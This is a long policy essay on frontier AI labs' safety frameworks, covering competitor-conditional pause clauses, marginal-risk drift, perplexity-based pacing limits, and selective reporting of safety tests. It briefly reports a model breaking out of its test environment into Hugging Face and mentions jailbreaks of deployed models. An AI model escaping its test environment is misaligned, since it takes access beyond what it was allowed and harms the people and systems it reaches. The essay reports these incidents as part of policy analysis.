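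Anthropic has made more of its safety policy depend on what rivals do. It originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI). It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

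Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that come with a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions before going on.

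Neither promise applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or too secretive for anyone to know whether it is. In the race game of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead makes the leader cut its precautions. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, a much weaker commitment.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this crossed Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. But under its policy, Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and its promise to delay while in the lead would apply only with clear evidence that OpenAI wasn't about to catch up.

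Other companies use comparisons that rivals can't shift so easily. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), compares a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to a "baseline without generative AI", which a competitor's chatbot doesn't alter. Meta's thresholds depend on how far "frontier AI would uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The baseline is fixed if "frontier AI" means the technology in general, but if it means Meta's own model, a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could mean that Meta's no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe.

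### Whether companies have used these clauses

If OpenAI formally used its clause, that should be easy to spot, because the company has to announce it. The obvious occasion would have been GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI added safeguards for that model. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen. These two cases suggest that such a clause has not been used, though they don't rule out a use elsewhere.

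Even if a company makes no announcement, outsiders can't be sure that rivals' releases didn't affect its safety decisions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of its ordinary procedure, and OpenAI has no separate duty to announce that a rival's model changed the decision. Companies also make the argument informally. Anthropic was reasoning about marginal risk when it judged that the jailbreak in Fable 5 was no more useful to an attacker than other public models.

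### The case for the clauses

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

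Flexible rules may also make companies more candid. A company that has promised to stop at a certain test result, but doesn't expect to keep the promise, has a reason to make the result unclear. Anthropic's new policy asks the company to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk rivals have already created. If this marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. I think these requirements are the better part of the flexible approach, provided the reports are as frank as the policy asks.

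The argument assumes that holding back alone achieves little and harms the company a lot. In Gan's model, rivals partly slowed down when one lab slowed alone, so restraint had some effect. Both companies have also held back without waiting for the others. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. But these delays were short, and a company that can withstand a six-week delay may not be able to withstand a year-long one.

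### How marginal risk drifts

It makes sense for one company to consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, when deciding on a single release. If a rival already sells an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers will use that one, and strict safeguards on the company's own model will mostly inconvenience honest customers.

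This reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose a determined attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one product, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of success is 10% with one product on the market, 19% with two, and 57% with eight. The eighth product adds just under 5 percentage points, less than half of what the first added. Each new product therefore looks safer than the one before, although its safeguards are no better.

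Capping the added risk doesn't solve this. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk already on the market, eight releases can multiply the original risk by 1.1⁸, or 2.14. The eighth passes the same test as the first but adds nearly twice as much risk. The big labs released five flagship models between September and November 2026, and at that pace eight releases would take less than half a year. The 10% is only an illustration, and new models partly replace old ones, which slows the growth.

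Measuring each addition against a fixed starting point would help a little, since eight releases would then bring the total to 1.8 times the original. Only a cap on the total would stop it from rising. No company can apply such a cap alone, and a cap would let whoever launched first use the whole allowance, giving companies another reason to rush.

To decide whether a model has reached the High level for biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold for that test stays fixed. However, OpenAI's response to the result can change. Its framework requires it to stay more protective than the offending rival, but the least careful developer determines how low that minimum is.

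The reasoning works much less well for models that misbehave on their own. An attacker who can use one company's model doesn't need another's, but a model that breaks out of its test environment adds to any damage other models have done. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model would have been just as serious if a competitor's model had broken in somewhere else the week before.

### What is left for the test to decide

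The objection to these clauses is that a test result that once settled what a company had to do now only starts a discussion, run by the company that wants to release the model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework, which was rewritten in 2026, after the study, scored highest at 34%. They warned that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

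The companies also lack the facts that their own rules depend on. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether one of its competitor scenarios applies. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, that they increasingly make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Without that information, a company can more easily find a reason to relax its safeguards than prove that the reason is good.

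The tests still influence some decisions. OpenAI's clause changes how strong the safeguards must be, and GPT-6 Astra's Critical result led the company to tighten them. But a tester who finds something alarming can no longer tell from the rules alone how the company will respond.

### Attempts at a shared rule

Both companies say they would rather have rules that bind everyone. In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

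The petition's signatories agreed on less than the list of names suggests. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked one. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed the petition's approach the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger.

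Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In such a game, a company would race even if it knew that its rivals had stopped, but several companies have said they would not. Lawfare quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If these companies mean what they say, they mainly need a way to check on one another, which is easier to provide than a punishment for defectors. However, a company may say this while counting on the condition never being met.

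In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step is verification, with every frontier lab admitting embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it, while training continues. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

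Altman said he agreed and would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much smaller commitment, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because that involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

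### A limit that everyone could measure

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, developers would have to show that they can monitor the model reliably. Shared limits require a common measure, and the suggested one is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

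In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki had argued for watching a general measure, log-perplexity, instead of tests for particular dangers. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 37% to 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and he wants a general measure because he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

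The most serious weakness he acknowledges is that perplexity does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would not have stopped GPT-5.2, although models had learned to reason through long problems in the meantime.

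Kaplan answered on December 4 that the measure would be easy to game. Companies usually tune their models to score well on benchmarks, but a limit would give them a reason to score worse. A lab could leave text resembling the test out of its training data, which would worsen the model's score with little effect on its other abilities. Or it could shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and make the model more capable with little change in its perplexity.

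An outside body could make the first trick harder by keeping a secret set of test texts. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal codebase, which other labs can't use. To counter the second trick, developers would need the other evaluations that Altman and Brockman want alongside perplexity, but models increasingly recognise those evaluations.

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In the race games, that knowledge makes two closely matched companies less careful. OpenAI published the scores anyway to start a common measure. Neither the essay nor the November proposal gives a number for the first limit.

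## What companies publish about their tests and what they omit

OpenAI published its perplexity scores even though they help its competitors. Economists have argued that competing companies should go much further and publish nearly everything they know about their products, including bad news, because customers will think worse of a company that stays silent. If this argument applied to safety tests, competition would push companies to report their results candidly even without a law requiring it.

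### Why silence should be expensive

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box, since anyone with three apples would have promised at least three. Likewise, a seller who promises at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

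Suppose five AI companies have tested their models for safety, each got a different grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and customers pay more for a safer model. If no company publishes its grade, customers can only assume that every model is average, a 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 would earn more by publishing, so they do. The three unpublished grades now average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The last two grades average 1.5, so the company with a 2 also publishes. Only the company with a 1 doesn't publish, and customers can infer its grade.

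Grossman thought it fairly obvious that competing sellers would disclose everything, and went on to show that even a monopolist would. So if AI companies withhold bad results, a lack of rivals can't be the reason.

The argument fits apples much better than AI models, because anyone can open the box and count the apples. Grossman contrasts them with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check that claim, because "best" has no agreed meaning and properly explaining the doctor's work might take four years of medical school. A company's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the standard in OpenAI's framework, is more like the doctor's. Customers who buy a model for coding soon find out whether it writes good code, but most will never learn whether it would have helped a stranger make a weapon.

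Companies also have less reason to publish test results if customers don't care about them. The victims of a biological weapon probably wouldn't be the company's customers, so a company with an excellent result on biological weapons may not be able to charge more for its model. Even customers who do care can't easily compare companies that run different tests, or the same test in different forms. Publishing can also be expensive if a bad result ends up in a lawsuit.

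Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but an AI company may never have run a given test, and customers can't tell an untested model from one whose maker is hiding the result. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each grade from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The companies that found a 3, 4 or 5 publish. The seven silent ones are the five that ran no test and the two that found a 1 and a 2, and their models average about 2.6. The company that found a 2 therefore looks better if it stays silent, and the process stops there.

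### Abilities and risks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twelve had tested their flagship model's abilities before release and published the results with it, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had done the same for its risks. Both counts cover the same companies and models, so general secretiveness can't explain the gap. Wan and colleagues point out that good ability scores help to sell a model, while reporting its risks could make lawsuits more likely. The gap is what we would expect from the economists' argument if customers pay for ability and mostly ignore risk.

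Even the ability results were hard to check. Only two companies published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and none said how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

The average score on the index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, and the researchers made some questions stricter. They also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies that submitted no report. The ranking of the six companies scored in all three years is better evidence of change. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last in that group and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. New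 questions would explain this only if they were especially unfavorable to those two companies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 transparency ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, rivalry encourages a company to avoid looking less transparent than its peers, but not to do more than that. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of the questions and stay in business. But IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, and IBM probably has fewer secrets worth protecting than a frontier lab.

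### Missing and late reports

A company can withhold its test results by publishing no report. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report and didn't answer questions about whether one existed, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what companies had reported by mid-2025, lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1 and at least ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

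Other reports came out after the products they covered. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't appeared. Fortune reported that when a card came out, an AI governance expert called it meagre, and Google said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". The fuller report was dated June 27. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the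 model.

Google and OpenAI could both say that they had kept their commitments, because they decided which releases those commitments covered. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, and Google did not think that a preview people were already using required the full report yet. A late report is less harmful than a missing one because outsiders can eventually check it, but customers who have already built the model into their work are much less likely to act on it.

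These examples all date from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety results for the flagship models they released in the autumn of 2026, but by then laws in California and the European Union had begun to require some disclosure, so competition may not be the reason. For these companies, what the reports contain now matters more than whether they are published.

### What a detailed report can leave out

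*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what a company should say about its chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's met no more than 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were partly met by at least one company, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another's reporting.

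Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers who saw only Google's chart could not have known that the model was near expert level.

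The choice of test can also hide differences between models. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and it scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. Using it could mislead readers, even though OpenAI may well not have intended to hide anything. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, and for another test, OpenAI had made the questions harder and explained the change clearly.

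Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether answering them required simple facts or difficult planning. None of the three companies said which results would have changed its overall conclusion about the model. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how they would combine into a verdict. If a company doesn't specify this, it can explain away almost any score after seeing it, and readers can't tell how close the model came to a higher risk level.

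The sample was small and covered one season and one field of risk, and the scoring depended on the researchers' judgement. They chose companies that were already among the most open, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

### Testing 27 versions and showing one

A company can also choose which version of its model to show. The best measurements of this practice come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, or at least 43 counting those on the site's image leaderboard. Companies could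 withdraw the versions they didn't like and publish only the best score.

To see how much this helps, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies differed by no more than the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. How much it gains is less clear. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation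 was arbitrary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. It also said that the gain disappears as people cast new votes after the release. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it.

Collecting new votes removes the luck from a model's score, but a company still gains an advantage by picking the version that voters prefer. LMArena considers that a good thing because it helps companies find their best model, but it helps customers only if they get the same model. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it gave to users, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

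The site has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes come in. A company that wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately, so readers don't know how many versions lost.

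In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead lost statistical support. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance, and picking the best one inflates the score less. Under the researchers' assumptions, picking the best of 27 related versions inflates a score about as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They also checked 394 cases on another leaderboard in which one model ranked just above the next. In 391 of them, the lead lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden versions.

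These findings concern rankings of ability, and they apply only partly to safety tests. A company with 27 candidate models should choose the best-behaved one, but it shouldn't publish the score that led to that choice, because part of the score was luck. It should test the chosen model again with new questions, much as Arena now waits for new votes. For dangerous abilities, the incentive is the opposite, because a low score makes release easier. The company should therefore publish the highest score that any of its set-ups produced.

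Hidden safety tests would also be much harder to count. Singh and colleagues found Meta's versions because they appeared on a public website, but outsiders can't see tests run inside a company. Their study shows that companies will test many versions and publish the best when a ranking matters to them and the rules allow it, though it provides no evidence that any company has done this with safety results. A safety result that decides whether a company can release a model may matter even more than a ranking.

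### The grades in 2026

For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. On risk assessment, which covers testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The reviewers noted that no company had run a trial measuring how much its flagship model helps people do something harmful, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

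The grades for information sharing were higher, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the category also covers things other than test reporting, such as whether a company publishes its standing instructions to the model. Two of its ten indicators are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The higher grades therefore don't show that the companies report their tests better than they run them.

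The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that tests badly from one that tests well and keeps quiet. It also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. The economists' argument fails because of these same gaps. Ordinary customers are unlikely to know what a company's silence means when seven experts with a survey couldn't tell.

### Reasons for silence

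Companies have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests. A full account of how testers brought out a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers do the same and give competitors useful techniques. Published test questions can also end up in training data and make the test unreliable.

Reed and colleagues take these concerns seriously but think that companies can often work around them. A company can publish one example question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did for a biological test in 2024. It can also show its full methods to an outsider, who then publicly confirms that the testing was sound. Secrecy is a poor reason for Google to leave out human scores, since researchers had already published those scores for the same tests. It also doesn't explain why a company would publish a report late or fail to say which results would have changed the conclusion.

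Companies have some reason to fear that candour will count against them, and the 2026 index contains an example. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a model. It said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers treated this as a weakness, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. No other company received that recommendation, although others may have done the same or worse.

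The penalty was light, since OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment and the institute described it as the leader in that category. xAI didn't benefit from silence either. For the first time, it failed to return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, though the reviewers had many other complaints about it. OpenAI's example also isn't evidence about lost sales or lawsuits, which companies probably fear more than a critical paragraph. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 over a jailbreak gives any company a reason to keep a flaw quiet until it has a fix, though the suspension wasn't a punishment for candour.

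OpenAI's answer looked bad partly because there were no others to compare it with. The buyers in Grossman's model would have assumed that the eight companies that didn't answer had something worse to hide. The reviewers criticized the whole industry for paying too little attention to the risks of internal use, but they gave specific advice only to OpenAI, the one company that had answered.

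## The argument that rivalry improves testing

OpenAI received advice because it was open about its internal testing, while rivals that disclosed less did not. A more hopeful theory is that rivalry rewards careful companies. If one lab adopts a better safety practice and gains customers, staff or reputation from it, the others have to copy the practice to keep up. Anthropic's leaders call this a "race to the top". *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the phrase and expresses the hope that companies and governments will build on one another's safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) defines a race to the top as one that gives companies an incentive to strengthen their safeguards, the opposite of a race to the bottom.

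*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, argues that when companies publish their safety measures and someone else verifies them, a company that cuts corners stands out and attracts scrutiny. Without that verification, a company could copy the wording of a rival's policy and skip the work behind it.

The theory combines several mechanisms, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

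### Customers and staff

Competition for customers improves safety if customers can tell which model is safer, care about the difference and can switch. These conditions roughly hold for faults that users run into themselves. *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (Adler, 2025) gives the example of a chief executive who announced on a Sunday that fixes for a model were coming, some that day. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models with trustworthiness problems at the time, and Adler expected that once one company found a fix, competition would push the other to find one quickly.

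Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers from harm, and even features that protect the buyer can spread slowly. Bommasani and colleagues show this with the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the United States required belts in new cars only in 1968, after opposition from the car industry.

Amodei's examples of Anthropic's commitment to safety were expensive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, with real commercial consequences, and that its research into the inner workings of models had no commercial value for about four years. These choices may reflect well on Anthropic, but a rival that cared only about sales would have had no reason to copy them.

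Staff can see things customers can't, such as whether a bad test result changed a launch. They put pressure on a company if they are willing to leave over its safety record. Anthropic's founding is the clearest case. Amodei said he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders were not taking seriously the need to develop AI safely. Their departure gave OpenAI a competitor that cared more about safety, but it also added to the number of companies competing to develop AI.

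More recent evidence is more limited. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A reader commented on the essay that people had made career decisions based on the old promise to pause. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true but had seen few specifics about who had relied on what.

Companies can also stop staff from telling applicants what they know. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists reported its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index. In the 2026 edition, reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

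### How safety frameworks spread

Rivals can copy a practice only if they can see it, and they will copy it more readily if it takes little money or effort. Safety frameworks are the example that Anthropic cites most often. It published the first one in September 2023, and according to its own 2026 account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Amodei exaggerated when he later said that "the other companies all followed suit" in that time, since Adler points out that Meta took 17 months. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework.

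It is hard to tell how much of this was due to rivalry. METR, a non-profit, introduced the idea in 2023, and Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch it, so some companies may have been responding to METR rather than to Anthropic. Governments also pushed companies to publish frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined them since. Meta published its framework after that promise. The quick moves by OpenAI and Google DeepMind are better evidence of imitation.

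The companies also copied some parts of the frameworks more than others. All twelve frameworks describe some form of oversight, and eleven cover preventing theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Only seven express an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. A framework can't work unless testers do this well, because if they underestimate a model, they will never trigger the framework's rules.

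Companies imitated safeguards as well as documents. Anthropic reports that some have built filters for biological weapons requests that resemble its own. Companies can also make copying easier by giving away their test software. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which one model probes another for misbehaviour in simulated conversations. Rivals that use such a tool can run more tests at little cost, but those tests will miss any problems the tool can't detect.

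### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 companies on eight commitments about safety testing, security and public trust, which most of the companies had signed in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one it had published enough evidence of meeting by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every case separately, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

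OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average for all 16 companies was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

We would expect this gap if rivals in a shared forum pushed one another to do better. The forum also publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so it could plausibly have had an effect. But its members include the leading American developers, which have more staff to write public documents than small companies do, and companies that already cared about safety were probably more likely to join. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after the four founders, and had the lowest scores of the six. Membership may improve a company's practices over time, or the most safety-minded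 companies may have joined first.

Membership also raised the score directly. One indicator is for having a forum that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded it largely for membership in this forum. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this effect accounts for at most about a tenth of the gap.

Showing that the forum caused the difference would require each company's record from before and after it joined. Wang and colleagues had data from only one point in time, and they acknowledge that the public can't tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. They also counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

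One comparison in the study avoids part of this problem because it concerns the same sixteen companies. All of them reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk listed in the commitments.

### A year of public grades

A public ranking improves testing if companies care about their rank and can raise it only by doing better work. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in both July 2025 and July 2026, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

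| Company | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2025 | Risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C− | C+ |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |

The average overall score rose only from 1.40 to 1.47, because xAI's score fell and cancelled most of the others' gains. In risk assessment, OpenAI and Google DeepMind caught up with Anthropic, which stayed at the same level. It looks like they copied a leader that had stopped improving. But the changes are small, and only four reviewers sat on both panels. The institute also raised the number of indicators from 33 to 37, so some of the changes may come from the grading.

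One of the leader's best practices didn't spread. In 2025 Anthropic was the only company running trials with human participants to measure biological risk, and none of the flagship models in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had gone through one. These studies are the most informative test, but Anthropic, which had supported a large laboratory trial, says they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

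The best sign that the index influences companies is that some have disclosed more about their whistleblowing policies. In 2025 the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish full policies, as OpenAI had. A year later Anthropic had done so, and Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details or related material. Publishing a policy is easy, however, and the institute had told the companies exactly what to do. A company that ran better tests couldn't be as confident of a better grade.

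### Rivals that look for faults

A competitor has the skill to find weaknesses in a model and might win customers by exposing them. This improves testing only if the competitor also has access to the model, permission to test it and something to gain from publishing the results. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement in 2025. Amazon, which develops its own models, reportedly found the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, but Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so rivalry may not have been the motive.

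Rivals often have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak written for one language model can often be reused against others. A company that publicises a competitor's weakness may therefore expose the same weakness in its own model, and will want to fix that first. A fault that only the competitor has is safer to publicise, but doing so reveals little about the risks that the whole industry shares. Bommasani and colleagues also found that many companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, so researchers who test without permission risk a ban or legal action.

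### When companies copy a retreat

Imitation can also weaken safety practices. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally by mid-2026. In December 2025, METR had counted all four among eight companies whose frameworks contained conditions for halting development. METR recorded only whether a framework had such conditions, so a count like this can rise or hold steady while the promises get weaker.

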